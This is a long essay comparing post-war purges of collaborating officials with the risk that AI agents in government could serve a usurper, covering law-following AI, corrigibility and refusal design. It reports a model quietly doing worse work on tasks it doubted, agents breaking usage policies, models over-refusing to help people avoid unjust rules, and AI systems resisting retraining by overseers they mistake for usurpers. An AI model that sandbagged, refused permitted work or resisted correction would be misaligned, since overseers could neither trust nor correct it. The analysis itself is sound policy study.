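The Dutch government in London prepared its purge while the country was still under occupation. Under a decree of January 1944, ministers could dismiss officials who had been disloyal to the Kingdom, the Queen or the government, or who seemed unlikely to help faithfully in rebuilding the country. According to the Nationaal Archief's *Inventaris van het archief van het Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken* (1998), the only penalty at first was dismissal with the loss of all rights, including the pension, and officials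 could not appeal. The government introduced appeals in May 1945, lighter penalties in August and honourable dismissal in October. Officials in the south, which the Allies liberated first, therefore often received harsher punishments than their colleagues in the north.

Under the October decree, a minister could dismiss anyone whose attitude during the occupation made it impossible to keep them in their post. This standard was so vague that everyone who had kept working became more or less suspect, even though the 1937 directives had told them to stay on. Any citizen could file a complaint, and some people used complaints against an unpopular boss or a rival for promotion. Few complaints succeeded while the accused could see who had made them, but the authorities later kept the names confidential.

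Louis Beel, the interior minister, had promised to finish the purge by 1 January 1946. To save time, he let provincial commissioners and the mayors of the four largest cities settle minor cases, although nobody had yet examined some of these men's own conduct. The central purge body objected that he was putting speed before care, and its members resigned in November 1945. Their successors got through as many as 80 files a day, but the purge lasted until January 1949. It ended partly because the finance minister refused to keep paying for it.

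Bakker counts about 30,000 files and 10,558 dismissals by 5 April 1946. The Nationaal Archief gives only 6,300 dismissals as of August 1946, with 8,000 of 27,000 cases still open. These figures cannot describe the same group of people, so the true number is uncertain by several thousand. Mayors fared worse than most. Of the 950 whose conduct the authorities examined, 509 lost their posts. The government removed Nazi mayors automatically. It judged the others partly by how useful they would be after the war, and a mayor with a reputation for firmness could usually stay.

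The Nationaal Archief's *Inventaris van het archief van het Ministerie van Justitie* (2000) records 5,515 closed cases involving police officers by December 1946. The officer lost both his job and his rights in 1,745 of them, received a lighter penalty in 1,186, and received no penalty in 2,221.

The outcomes for the most senior officials varied widely:

| Official | Post during the occupation | Finding | Outcome |
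|---|---|---|---|
| Karel Frederiks | Secretary-general, interior | Had weakened resistance to the Germans | Honourable dismissal |
| Max Hirschfeld | Secretary-general, economic affairs | Praise from a committee under a leading industrialist | Honourable discharge at his own request, with thanks |
| Robert Verwey | Secretary-general, social affairs | Had helped send Dutch workers to Germany, which amounted to disloyalty | Dismissal with 70 percent of his pension rights |
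| J.J. Schrieke | Secretary-general, justice, and member of the Dutch Nazi party | Had aided the enemy | Death sentence, commuted to 20 years; release in 1955 |
| Jacob Lentz | Head of the population registers | Had helped with registration for forced labour and with new ration cards | Three years in prison |

Hirschfeld went on to manage American Marshall aid for the government and to represent the Netherlands in Indonesia.

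### The missing charge

None of these findings concerned the persecution of the Jews. Lentz's conviction covered forced labour and a ration card meant to cut the resistance off from food, but not his central register of Jews. Verwey had sent nearly 8,000 Jews to work camps inside the Netherlands, from which the Germans took them to Westerbork, but his judges counted only the workers he had helped send to Germany. Those who judged Frederiks even credited him with preventing much suffering by staying in office.

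The wording of the 1944 decree partly explains this. An official could register Jews accurately and still be loyal to the Queen. But from August 1945 ministers could also dismiss anyone who had seriously failed to maintain the "correct attitude" during the occupation. That standard was broad enough to cover handing over a list of Jewish residents, so the law allowed the committees to consider it.

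A likelier reason is that too many people had taken part. Nearly all the country's officials had signed the form about Jewish descent in 1940, including J. Donner, a supreme court judge who became the court's president in 1946. If signing had been grounds for dismissal, almost nobody would have been left to run the ministries or the purge. Forced labour and ration cards were safer subjects for the purge because they had threatened the majority and the resistance, whose members sat on many of the early committees.

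Bakker states that no Dutch official was punished for helping with anti-Jewish measures, apart from some policemen who had robbed or abused their victims. In November 1946 A.C.G. van Proosdij, a lawyer who chaired the purge committee for the Amsterdam police, complained that nobody had yet dealt with the organised police help in rounding up Jews. Senior officers who had led it were still in their posts, and he wrote that they seemed to have managed to stop the purge just as it reached them. The government set up a special commission on the question in January 1947, when the justice ministry had already closed about three-quarters of all the police cases it would ever open. The commission reported in April 1948.

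### Four other countries

Borge and Vaale (2026), in *Utro tjenere*, compare the share of public officials who lost their posts or received another sanction after liberation.

| Country | Officials sanctioned | Later relief |
|---|---:|---|
| Norway | 8.5% | Courts could fully review dismissals for unworthy conduct from May 1947 |
| Netherlands | 6.1% | Up to 70% of pension rights restored from November 1946 |
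| France | 2.7% | Amnesty laws in 1951 and 1953 |
| Denmark | Under 1% | Appeal court from 1947, which mostly upheld earlier decisions |
| Belgium | Under 1% | Laws restoring rights in 1948 and public posts in 1949; penalties revised in 1951 |

These figures are rough. The Norwegian one is the share of state officials who had belonged to Quisling's party, Nasjonal Samling; members normally lost their jobs. For France, Montbeyre cites a 1948 government count of 16,113 proposed sanctions among about 1.5 million staff, or 1.1 percent. That count includes employees of nationalised companies and was made while the purge was still going on. But no likely correction would bring Denmark's figure close to Norway's.

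Officials in Norway and Denmark could lose their posts for belonging to a Nazi party or for "unworthy" national conduct. Denmark investigated only 1,100 officials and charged 600 before a special court, which sanctioned 380, dismissing 300 of them. Norway suspended about 5,500 state officials or refused to confirm their appointments. Borge and Vaale estimate that 2,000 to 3,000 Norwegian officials who had held their posts since before the war were dismissed, most of them for fairly minor conduct.

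This difference arose mainly from how Germany had ruled the two countries. In Norway, Nasjonal Samling had been in government, and many officials joined it because they feared for their jobs or wanted promotion. Danish officials faced no such pressure. Because Denmark's elected government had chosen to cooperate with Germany, the whole administration had helped the Germans to some extent, and Danish courts could hardly treat that help as an offence.

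Norway's procedure was also harsher. The employer decided whether an official's conduct had been unworthy, and suspended officials had no right to complain. In 1947 the Norwegian Supreme Court heard the case of a police chief who had joined the party in September 1940. The judges unanimously found that he had never sympathised with it and had supported illegal resistance work, but they still removed him because a man in such a prominent post should have been firmer.

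A parish priest in Enebakk, who had not joined the party, stayed at his post when most Norwegian priests resigned in protest against the regime at Easter 1942. A lower court let him keep his parish, but in November 1948 the Supreme Court removed him by three votes to two. He lost his parish for staying, a decision for which Frederiks had received credit. The priest knew that almost all his colleagues had left, which makes his choice harder to excuse, but it is hard to see why his case was worse than that of the Norwegian judges in the lower courts, whose chief justice had told them to stay.

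The Danish court could be strict too. It dismissed a 63-year-old lamplighter who had joined the Danish Nazi party under pressure from his German-born wife, even though he had never paid his dues and had left the party as soon as she died. The court let him keep three-quarters of his pension. An elderly clerk in Copenhagen lost her job and her whole pension after eight colleagues testified that she had supported Germany's war aims and welcomed the persecution of the Jews and the arrest of the Danish police.

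Denmark and Norway both punished officials under rules that had been unclear or absent when they acted. The Danish Nazi party was legal throughout the occupation, but parliament passed retroactive laws after the liberation, which the Danish constitution did not forbid. Norway's constitution did forbid them, so its exile government treated party membership as already punishable under older law. For other conduct, the Norwegian authorities stretched a 1918 law on improper behaviour by officials to cover political disloyalty. Denmark was at least open about punishing past conduct under new laws, whereas a Norwegian clerk who had read the 1918 law in 1940 would have had little reason to think it applied to his politics.

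**France.** An ordinance of 27 June 1944 allowed sanctions against officials on four grounds: helping the occupier, hindering the French or Allied war effort, harming constitutional institutions or basic public freedoms, and profiting from Vichy's laws. The public freedoms ground improved on the Dutch rules because it could cover an official who interned innocent people but considered himself a patriot. But somebody had to bring the case, and Maurice Papon, for example, stayed in public service and later became a minister.

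The people who judged officials also had their own interests. Three of the six members of the purge commission at the Paris police headquarters came from the communist-led resistance network in the force. They had to judge policemen who had spent the occupation hunting communists. They knew better than anyone what those policemen had done, but it is hard to believe they were impartial.

In the autumn of 1944 even the Belgian boxing, tennis and football federations were purging their members. *Onverwerkt verleden* (Dhondt and Huyse, 1991) argues that after a left-wing government took office in August 1945, the left tried to use the purge of politics and the civil service against the right. At the same time, the military courts went from about 900 judgments a month to about 1,700. *Onverwerkt verleden* dates the law restoring rights to June 1948 and the one restoring public posts to May 1949,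 so the reversal began within a year of the courts finishing most of their work. A purge that one party uses against another is likely to lose support when the government changes.

### The case for a thorough purge and the case for continuity

Supporters of a thorough purge argue that officials who did serious harm could do it again or hide what they and their colleagues did. This is a strong reason to remove police chiefs, prosecutors and heads of personnel, who control investigations and appointments, but a much weaker reason to remove a lamplighter.

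They also argue that people will not trust an office that keeps abusers on its staff. OHCHR makes this point especially about victims. A Jewish woman who came back to Amsterdam in 1945 might have had to report a burglary to the policeman who had arrested her parents. She could hardly have trusted him, though most people may have been quite content with him.

Courts rarely have the time or evidence to try everyone, so without a purge most wrongdoers would face no consequences. Dismissing officials takes less work than convicting them, but largely because officials facing dismissal have fewer procedural rights, as the suspended Norwegian officials found.

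Some also hope that a purge will deter future officials, but that depends on which conduct it punishes. A Dutch official who followed the cases after 1945 could have concluded that he wouldn't be punished for registering a minority as long as nobody doubted his loyalty to the Queen.

The weakest premise in the case for removing officials is that the state can find replacements. It may be able to replace a few hundred managers within months, but not the staff of every school and waterworks.

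People who want to keep the existing staff start from this last problem. A returning government must feed people at once, and OHCHR accepts that "imperfect public service is usually preferable to no service at all". In September 1946 Ganshof, Belgium's chief military prosecutor, similarly warned that prosecuting industrialists who had worked for the enemy could disrupt the country's recovery. But this reasoning lets people escape punishment by becoming indispensable, which rewards those who took on the most under the old regime.

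Supporters of continuity add that most officials have no strong political views and will serve the new government as readily as they served the last one. They are probably right, but the same readiness made these officials useful to the occupier. A government that keeps them all for that reason also keeps the weakness that the next usurper will exploit.

Their third reason is that dismissed officials may turn against the new order, particularly if they lose their pensions and have no hope of returning. The Netherlands also had nearly 200,000 people in internment camps after the war, and the review *Snel, streng en rechtvaardig* describes them as a heavy burden on a poor country that had to rebuild. The risk of resentment is a good reason for short bans and partial pensions, but not for leaving a torturer in charge of a prison.

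The two arguments are strongest for different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. A government needs most of its tax clerks and can trust them with the work, but it can usually do without the head of the political police. West Germany and Iraq show what happened when governments followed one argument much further than the other.

### West Germany in 1951

After 1945 the Allies dismissed large numbers of German officials who had been in the Nazi party. Many other officials had lost their posts because they had fled from the east. In April 1951 the West German parliament passed a law for both groups with no votes against. It gave them a claim to a new post or a pension, and public employers had to fill at least a fifth of their posts with them. The law excluded people whom the denazification tribunals had put in the two most serious categories, but there were very few of them.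 It also excluded most former Gestapo staff, but not those who had been transferred there as part of their ordinary careers.

West Germany did not collapse or return to dictatorship after it readmitted officials who had been removed. It needed their skills, and secure jobs gave them a reason to accept the new state. This supports both arguments for continuity, that a new state needs experienced officials and that excluding them causes resentment. But these officials had spent years out of office and returned under rules they had not written. When they came back, a new constitution was in force, Allied troops were still in the country and the economy was growing quickly.

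The damage was greatest in the institutions that should have investigated the past. The historians Manfred Görtemaker and Christoph Safferling found that 90 of the 170 people who held senior posts in the federal justice ministry between 1949 and 1973 had been members of the Nazi party. In 1968 an obscure amendment shortened the time limit for prosecuting many accessories to murder, and cases against officials who had organised killings from their desks in Berlin collapsed. Historians still disagree about whether Eduard Dreher, one of the ministry's leading experts on criminal law and a former prosecutor at a Nazi special court, intended this result.

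Hans Globke's career also shows the limits of judging people by party membership. Globke never joined the Nazi party, but as an interior ministry official he co-wrote a legal commentary on the race laws of 1935. From 1953 to 1963 he ran the West German chancellor's office.

### Iraq in 2003

On 16 May 2003 Paul Bremer, the head of the American-led occupation authority in Iraq, ordered that everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath party be removed from public employment. Ordinary full members were also to be removed if they worked in the top three layers of management in a ministry, university or hospital. Article 54 of the Fourth Geneva Convention allows an occupier to remove officials, but the order was based on party rank and did not require evidence that a person had done harm. It allowed exceptions only case by case.

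The order removed at least 30,000 people, and some estimates are much higher. Thousands of them were teachers, many of whom had joined the party to get or keep their jobs. The authority had no comparable group of trained people to replace them. In April 2004 Bremer said the policy had been badly implemented and that many teachers could return.

Iraq is therefore strong evidence against assuming that replacements will be available. It is weaker evidence about resentment, because other things went wrong at about the same time. Looters had wrecked most of the ministry buildings in April, before the order. A week after it, Bremer also dissolved the army, which left several hundred thousand armed, trained men without work. Some former officers later joined the insurgency, but they might have done so even if civilian employees such as schoolteachers had kept their jobs.

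Iraq does not show that all purges fail. A narrower order could have removed the heads of the security services and everyone with a record of abuse, and kept teachers in their jobs until someone had reviewed their cases. This would have required files and investigators, which the authority lacked in its first weeks, but it could still have suspended the most powerful officials immediately and postponed decisions about the rest.

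### Vetting after communism

The countries of central and eastern Europe had more time. Their communist governments fell in 1989 and 1990, mostly without fighting, and the secret police left files showing who had worked for them. The lustration laws that followed differed in how they treated officials with such a past. Czechoslovakia barred former secret police officers, their informers and high party officials from senior public posts in 1991. Hungary let officials choose between resigning quietly and having their past published. Poland let officials keep their posts if they admitted their past, and punished only those who lied.

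Susanne Choi and Roman David tested these approaches with survey experiments in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland. People read stories about an official with a compromising past, which varied in whether he was dismissed, was exposed or confessed. Dismissal and confession both increased people's trust in government, while exposure by itself did little. So a state may be able to regain some trust and keep the official's skills if he confesses. But the participants were reacting to a short story about a stranger, and victims might be less forgiving of someone they knew.

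Cynthia Horne compared countries across the region and found more trust in public institutions where vetting was wider and compulsory, but she did not find the same pattern for trust between people. Countries that vetted thoroughly also differed from the others in many other ways, including wealth and how well their governments worked, so vetting may explain only part of the difference in trust. Neither study measured whether officials behaved better afterwards, which matters most for preventing future collaboration.

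### Norway's eight chief officers

When Quisling's government ended with the German capitulation on 8 May 1945, Norway had to replace the leadership of its ministries within hours, and the lawful ministers were still in London. According to the Norwegian government's *Secretaries General in Oslo 1945*, the exile government had already chosen eight chief officers to lead the ministries, in agreement with the Home Front. They took over justice and the police, finance, food supply and reconstruction, social affairs, trade, labour, agriculture, and church and education.

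The chief officers' main task was to reconnect the ministries with the lawful government and restore their structure of 9 April 1940, the day Germany invaded Norway. (For an automated system, the nearest equivalent would be restoring a version from before the usurpation.) Two ministers reached Oslo on 12 May 1945, and the rest of the government's delegation came the next day. On 14 May the delegation began work, and the chief officers became advisers to the ministers.

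Norway could therefore put lawful leaders in charge of its ministries before it had decided which of the thousands of officials under them were guilty. It suspended suspects at the same time. In the liberated south of the Netherlands, by contrast, a temporary military administration could only suspend officials, and many of them waited months to learn whether they still had a job.

The plan depended on favourable conditions. The German forces in Norway surrendered without a final battle, the ministry buildings were intact, and the government in London and the resistance agreed on the names. Iraq had none of these conditions in 2003. But choosing eight people in advance took very little effort, and the chief officers served for less than three months before the government abolished their role on 1 August 1945.

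## How far AI systems resemble officials

Norway's exile government could put eight people in charge of the ministries in 1945 because thousands of officials below them were ready to take orders. A usurper depends on the same readiness, and some officials refuse. Several writers on AI policy fear that this check on power will disappear as AI agents take over officials' work. Their argument has four steps:

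- A ruler cannot govern without soldiers, police and officials.
- These people can refuse an order, delay it or leak it to the press.
- An AI agent built only to obey will do none of these things.
- Its limits therefore have to be in place before anyone tries to misuse it.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies this argument to future AI systems that outperform the best human experts. In one of its scenarios, a popular president installs AI agents throughout the executive branch and demands that they put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it. The resignations achieve little because the president no longer needs willing replacements. Forethought recommends that developers add rules against helping with coups to their models' instructions. It also recommends that no single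 person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda published by Lawfare and the Institute for Law & AI, gives several reasons why American officials resist unlawful orders. The law protects them if they refuse to break it, a later government may prosecute them if they obey, and they have convictions of their own. By default, none of this applies to an AI agent. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison because employees and officers spoke up, but agencies will want AI systems that keep secrets.

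Speed is another concern in the research agenda, because AI systems could act before a court can stop them. Dutch officials took more than seven months to complete the central register of Jews in 1941. An AI agent with access to the same records might produce such a list within minutes.

The history of occupation gives stronger evidence that rulers need staff than that staff refuse. Almost every Dutch official signed the form about Jewish descent in 1940. But a few refusals can still matter, as when Dutch mayors delayed the call-up of young men for work in Germany. Automating officials' work would remove this check, which usually failed but sometimes worked. A usurper would still need people to maintain the power stations and data centres, at least until robots could do that work.

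### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal for building limits into AI systems. It warns against "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principal and obey the law only when breaking it would leave the principal worse off. A law-following AI is also loyal, but it refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. It would have to obey core laws, such as constitutional and criminal law, but not necessarily every minor rule. To make this possible, the law would give AI agents duties without giving them the rights of a person.

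O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, imagine AI henchmen at the American tax agency that choose political opponents for audits and leave no record of that decision. They suggest that Congress pay for government AI agents only if the government first shows, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law.

Developers could train agents to follow ethical principles rather than the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give several reasons to prefer the law: democratic legislatures made it, it is contained in a small set of authoritative texts, and there are established ways to settle disputes about its meaning. These reasons are good in a working democracy but weaker after a usurpation, when the legislature may be closed, the usurper publishes the official gazette, and the courts may have new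 judges.

Suppose a usurper dissolves parliament on 1 March. Ten days later he issues two decrees. One raises pensions by 5 percent, and the other orders the benefits office to list every claimant who belongs to an opposition party. An AI agent runs the office, and its response depends on which law its designers told it to follow.

| Law the agent follows | Pension increase | List of opponents | Main weakness |
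|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the gazette publishes | Pays it | Makes the list | The usurper controls the gazette |
| What today's courts would probably decide | Depends on the judges | Depends on the judges | The usurper can replace the judges |
| The constitution as of 28 February | Keeps paying the old rate | Refuses | Nobody can make new rules for ordinary life |
| The gazette, except for a fixed list of forbidden tasks | Pays it | Refuses | Covers only the tasks on the list |

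O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to be able to track changes in the law. This ability is normally an advantage, but an agent that accepts every published text as law would serve a usurper as readily as a henchman would.

Another proposal is to have the agent predict how a court would rule, without taking into account its own ability to bribe or intimidate the judges. But the usurper may already have bribed or intimidated them, or may have appointed new ones, as the Norwegian justice minister did in 1941. Judges may also change their position, as Rhodesian judges did within two years on the legality of Smith's government.

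The agent could instead check whether a decree was made as the old constitution requires. This fits the proposal best, since constitutional law is among the core laws. But it would also block the pension increase, much as the Privy Council's majority left Rhodesia without a way to make new laws. Somebody would have to decide when the usurpation began, too. That would have been easy in Rhodesia, where Smith declared independence on a known day, but much harder in France, where parliament voted to give Pétain's government its powers.

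A fixed set of forbidden tasks avoids the problem of dates because the agent would refuse to compile lists of opponents under any government. Without those prohibitions, law-following AI protects people fairly well from a lawfully established government that breaks the law, but much less well from a usurper who rewrites it.

Even without a coup, it matters who interprets the law for AI agents. The American president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and might use this power to change what its AI agents refuse to do. If the agents followed the courts instead, one district judge could change the behaviour of all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest having a randomly chosen panel of judges hear such disputes first. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as follow it. If they do, a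 usurper could have one AI system draft a decree and another carry it out.

### Six differences between officials and AI agents

In 1944 the Germans threatened to seize the families of Dutch railway strikers, and Russian forces tortured workers at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Nobody can coerce an AI agent in these ways, so a well-trained refusal might hold where a person would give in. But fear of prison also stops some officials from committing crimes, and an AI agent has no such fear, so its training has to provide restraint as well as courage.

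An AI agent can decline a task, but it has no post to resign from. When an experienced official resigns, the usurper has to find a successor and may lose knowledge that nobody wrote down, whereas a usurper refused by an AI agent can try a different model. Forethought recommends that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers, which makes it harder for one company to control the state. The same practice may also give a usurper more alternatives if one system refuses.

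**Identical copies.** Suppose a usurper sends an unlawful order to 1,000 offices, and the official in each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. About 50 will refuse, and it is practically certain that at least one will. If copies of one AI model run all 1,000 offices and always decide alike, with the same 5 percent chance of refusing, the average is still 50 refusals, but there is a 95 percent chance that no office refuses and a 5 percent chance that all of them do.

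The contrast between independent officials and identical copies of a model is less sharp in practice, because officials influence each other and copies can behave differently when they have different information. Identical copies also have an advantage. Officials who would refuse if their colleagues did may each give in because they expect the others to, whereas a model that reliably refuses certain orders would refuse them in every office at once.

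Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, draw on research suggesting that a civil service is more stable when its officials have different moral outlooks, partly because some officials question instructions or report abuses. They worry that AI will leave government with too few people, and too little variety and independence among them, to resist extreme policies.

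Anyone who holds an AI model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can retrain it to drop its limits, whereas an occupier can threaten an official but cannot rewrite his convictions. If a ministry keeps the weights on its own servers, a usurper who seizes the ministry may get them too. If the supplier keeps them, the usurper needs the supplier's help, but so does the lawful government. Schmitz and Bryson warn that such dependence could expose a government to blackmail.

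O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments could use chips that run only certified law-following agents. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power, though it thinks no single party could remove some of them, such as technically enforced terms of service. Built-in limits are therefore most useful in the first days or weeks of a usurpation, before the new rulers have time to retrain or replace the system.

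**Records.** Historians found hardly any letters about how the Dutch railways organised deportations. In its 2026 policy proposals, Forethought argues that AI systems are easier to audit than people because they reason in writing and create records automatically. It wants American agencies to log their use of AI comprehensively and keep the logs as federal records. But the logs may not exist, since government contracts often require suppliers to keep no data. Schmitz and Bryson point out that digital records are not guaranteed to be complete or safe from alteration. A usurper could also search the logs for people who had asked how to leave the country.

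**Punishment.** A returning government can dismiss or imprison an official, but it can't meaningfully punish an AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an American prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal law that applies to "persons". If an AI agent running the prison did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a person, the staff were deceived and the state may be immune.

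Schmitz and Bryson would prevent this by requiring clear lines of responsibility that lead to humans. Another remedy, from the Papon ruling, is to make the state itself pay.

### The case against judging who is legitimate

A system that decides for itself whether its controllers are legitimate could do a lot of harm if it were wrong. A foreign state could forge reports of a coup so that a lawful government's AI systems stopped obeying it in a crisis. Real usurpers could present their takeover as a routine change of ministers.

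Because coups are rare, an AI system that tried to detect them would probably raise more false alarms than real ones. A country with a one in 1,000 chance of a coup each year would average 100 coups in 100,000 years. A system that detected 99 percent of coups but raised a false alarm in 1 percent of normal years would detect 99 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in eleven would be real. If every ministry used the same system, each false alarm could stop all of them at once.

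The error would also be hard to correct. A corrigible AI system lets its rightful overseers correct, retrain or stop it, but a system that mistakes those overseers for usurpers has a reason to resist them.

Developers have their own reasons to be cautious about letting models choose which instructions to obey. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to make that choice according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality at a very broad level. Many people would not want a private company to do this, especially in another country's government.

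This objection is strong against AI systems that pass judgement on governments or resist being shut down, but much weaker against systems that refuse particular tasks. An AI agent that never compiles lists of people for persecution does not have to determine who is lawfully in power, because even a lawful government is not entitled to such lists. The agent can also refuse while still letting its overseers stop or retrain it.

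If an AI system accepts correction, a usurper can retrain it too. The word "rightful" in the definition of corrigibility does not solve this, because a usurper with the right passwords may look exactly like a rightful overseer to the system. A system that resisted retraining by usurpers could also resist retraining by a lawful government that it mistook for a usurper. It is safer to let the system accept correction and to make it hard for any one person to gain the power to correct it.

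### Refusing, stopping and obstructing

Hidden obstruction sometimes worked well for officials, such as the Dutch official who delayed the German work booklet for years, but it is a bad model for AI systems. If an AI system secretly does poor work when it disapproves of a task, a lawful government cannot rely on any of its results or tell disobedience from a technical fault. This is already a practical concern, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had quietly done worse work on some tasks it had ethical doubts about.

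If an AI system refuses openly, a usurper learns what it won't do and can start looking for a replacement. But a lawful government can also see the refusal and correct it if it is mistaken. Officials affected by the refusal can see that something is wrong, which may encourage them to refuse too.

A system that stops completely refuses as openly as one that declines a single task, but it also cuts off people who need its ordinary services. Stopping a pension system leaves pensions unpaid, and stopping a system that controls cooling pumps could cause an accident. Stopping everything makes sense only when the harmful task cannot be separated from the rest of the system's work.

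### Developers' rules on illegitimate power

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains several commitments that would limit a usurper. The models should never facilitate crimes against humanity, torture, forced labour, persecution or mass surveillance. The company also promises not to allow their use for "eroding participation in civic processes". Obeying an order to register a minority for deportation would break these rules, whoever gave it, but a model might not recognise the purpose if it were told only that the register was for rations.

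The Model Spec also ranks instructions, putting OpenAI's own rules first, then those of developers who build services on its models, then those of users. A ministry that built a benefits service on one of these models would count as a developer. If a usurper took over the ministry's account, his instructions would presumably rank as high as the minister's had. When two of OpenAI's highest-ranked rules conflict, the model should default to inaction, which suits a chatbot better than a system that pays pensions.

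OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). This puts OpenAI closer to the corrigibility side of the argument. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, but criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious and they teach little about difficult cases. A disputed change of government would be one of those difficult cases.

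Models do not always follow such rules. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its products did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a 2026 study, tested AI agents in simulated workplaces for compliance with the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR. The best model reached 70 percent compliance, and models with downloadable weights reached at most 39 percent. All 16 models also did things that their makers' usage policies forbid, in between 2 and 79 percent of runs, and nine did so in most runs. The scenarios were deliberately adversarial, as a usurper's orders would be, so these rates would probably be lower in everyday use.

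Models can also uphold rules that don't deserve obedience. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests to get around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time. In 57.5 percent of cases they engaged with the reason the rule might not deserve obedience, but this often did not change their answer. Under a usurper, a model like this might refuse to help a citizen avoid an unjust decree, so a high refusal rate does not show that a model can protect people from illegitimate power.

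Fewer tests have looked directly at unlawful state orders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes one in which Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful military targeting orders and checked whether they refused. At the time, it was one of the few published evaluations of language models against the laws of war. *PowerBench* (2026) has since introduced a test of bias in how models handle requests that would shift power.

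*The Dictatorship Eval*, an attempt to test how models respond to authoritarian requests, raises a problem with all such tests. A model may refuse an ordinary user but comply with someone skilled at getting around its limits. A usurper in control of a ministry could employ such people and let them keep trying until the model complied.

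## Separating services to the population from services to the usurper

The Dutch order of November 1940 to withhold ration cards from workers who had left Germany without permission lasted only two months. The ministry of social affairs withdrew it under pressure from the director-general for food supply. According to Koopmans, the director-general argued that the ministry had exceeded its powers by interfering in rationing, and that withholding ration documents as a punishment was wrong.

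The argument about powers was persuasive because a different ministry ran the rationing system. The argument about punishment gives a more general rule, that a ration card exists to feed its holder, whatever the holder has done. The workers soon faced penal camps anyway, but for the time being the food supply was not used to hunt them.

A government can apply this rule to its AI systems in advance by sorting their tasks according to whom they serve.

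| Class of function | Examples | If it stops | Sensible default after a usurpation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Drinking water, the power grid | People may die within hours or days | Keep running |
| Population-serving | Pensions, hospitals | Hardship grows over days or weeks | Keep running under the last approved rules |
| Dual-use | Population register, identity checks, payments, rationing | People lose access to many other services | Keep serving individuals, but refuse to search for or exclude groups |
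| Regime-serving | Political policing, propaganda | The usurper loses a tool | Stop |

The classes apply to tasks rather than offices, because one office often does work in several classes. The 1937 benefit test assessed everything an official did as a whole, whereas a system whose tasks are classified separately can pay pensions and still refuse to list the pensioners who belong to a minority. A task can also change class. Supplying electricity is safety-critical, but a usurper who can remotely cut off individual households can use the supply to punish people.

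Dual-use functions are the hardest to deal with, because looking up an address to send a pension letter and looking it up to make an arrest are the same operation on the same record. Closing the population register would not help, because most other services depend on it. To give everyone one fair ration, for instance, an office has to know who exists and where they live and check that nobody collects twice, which also lets it see who has stopped collecting.

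### The second ration card

Dutch rationing depended on the population register from the start (Gruythuysen 1993, *Inventaris van het archief van het Centraal Distributiekantoor*). Only people in a register could get a ration card, which entitled them to coupons for food. Under the 1939 rules, the head of a household could sign for and collect the cards of everyone in it.

Friends could often collect coupons for someone in hiding. The main danger, according to Anne Frank House's *Distribution*, was that the registry would strike the person off. Their card then went on a block list, and officials had to confiscate it. This happened at the end of 1942 to the Van Pels family, who were hiding with Anne Frank. For unknown reasons, the others stayed on the register until late 1944. In March 1944 the eight people hiding there had five ration cards.

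Hanns Rauter, the SS and police chief, tried to close this gap with a second ration card, under a regulation that took effect on 13 December 1943. Every adult had to collect the new card in person, sign a summons and hand in the old card. An official cut a corner off the old card and stuck it on the new one. Applicants also needed a control seal on their identity card, according to the Regionaal Archief Tilburg, and the new card was valid only in the district that issued it. A lawful government could have introduced any of these rules to prevent fraud, but together they forced anyone who wanted rations to appear before an official.

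The plan failed because officials and the resistance supplied false papers at almost every step. In Amsterdam, registry staff issued thousands of registration cards in the names of Jews whom the Germans had deported but who were still on the register. Trusted managers in the hall where people collected the ration cards passed them to people in hiding. The missing corners came from the cards of dead people or from forgers. In the eastern town of Lochem, town hall staff slipped fake and outdated cards into the population register, according to Europe Remembers' *Issuing second distribution cards*. Dutch Nazis and pro-German policemen who helped fill in the 7,300 ration cards did not notice. In Tilburg, resistance members raided the registry on 25 January 1944 and took 105,000 seals.

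The Amsterdam officials provided about 20,000 cards, according to a brochure that the city's own press office published around 1945, so the figure may be too high. But the historian Gerard Trienekens also concluded that the plan had failed, and Rauter could see from the number of cards issued that people in hiding were getting food.

An automated system would probably have stopped this sabotage. It could have compared each application with the deportation lists within seconds and flagged a dead man's card number if it appeared twice.

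### Afghanistan's databases in 2021

When the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, they found digital identity and payroll systems that foreign donors had paid for. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six of them, which held fingerprints, iris scans, home addresses and the names of relatives.

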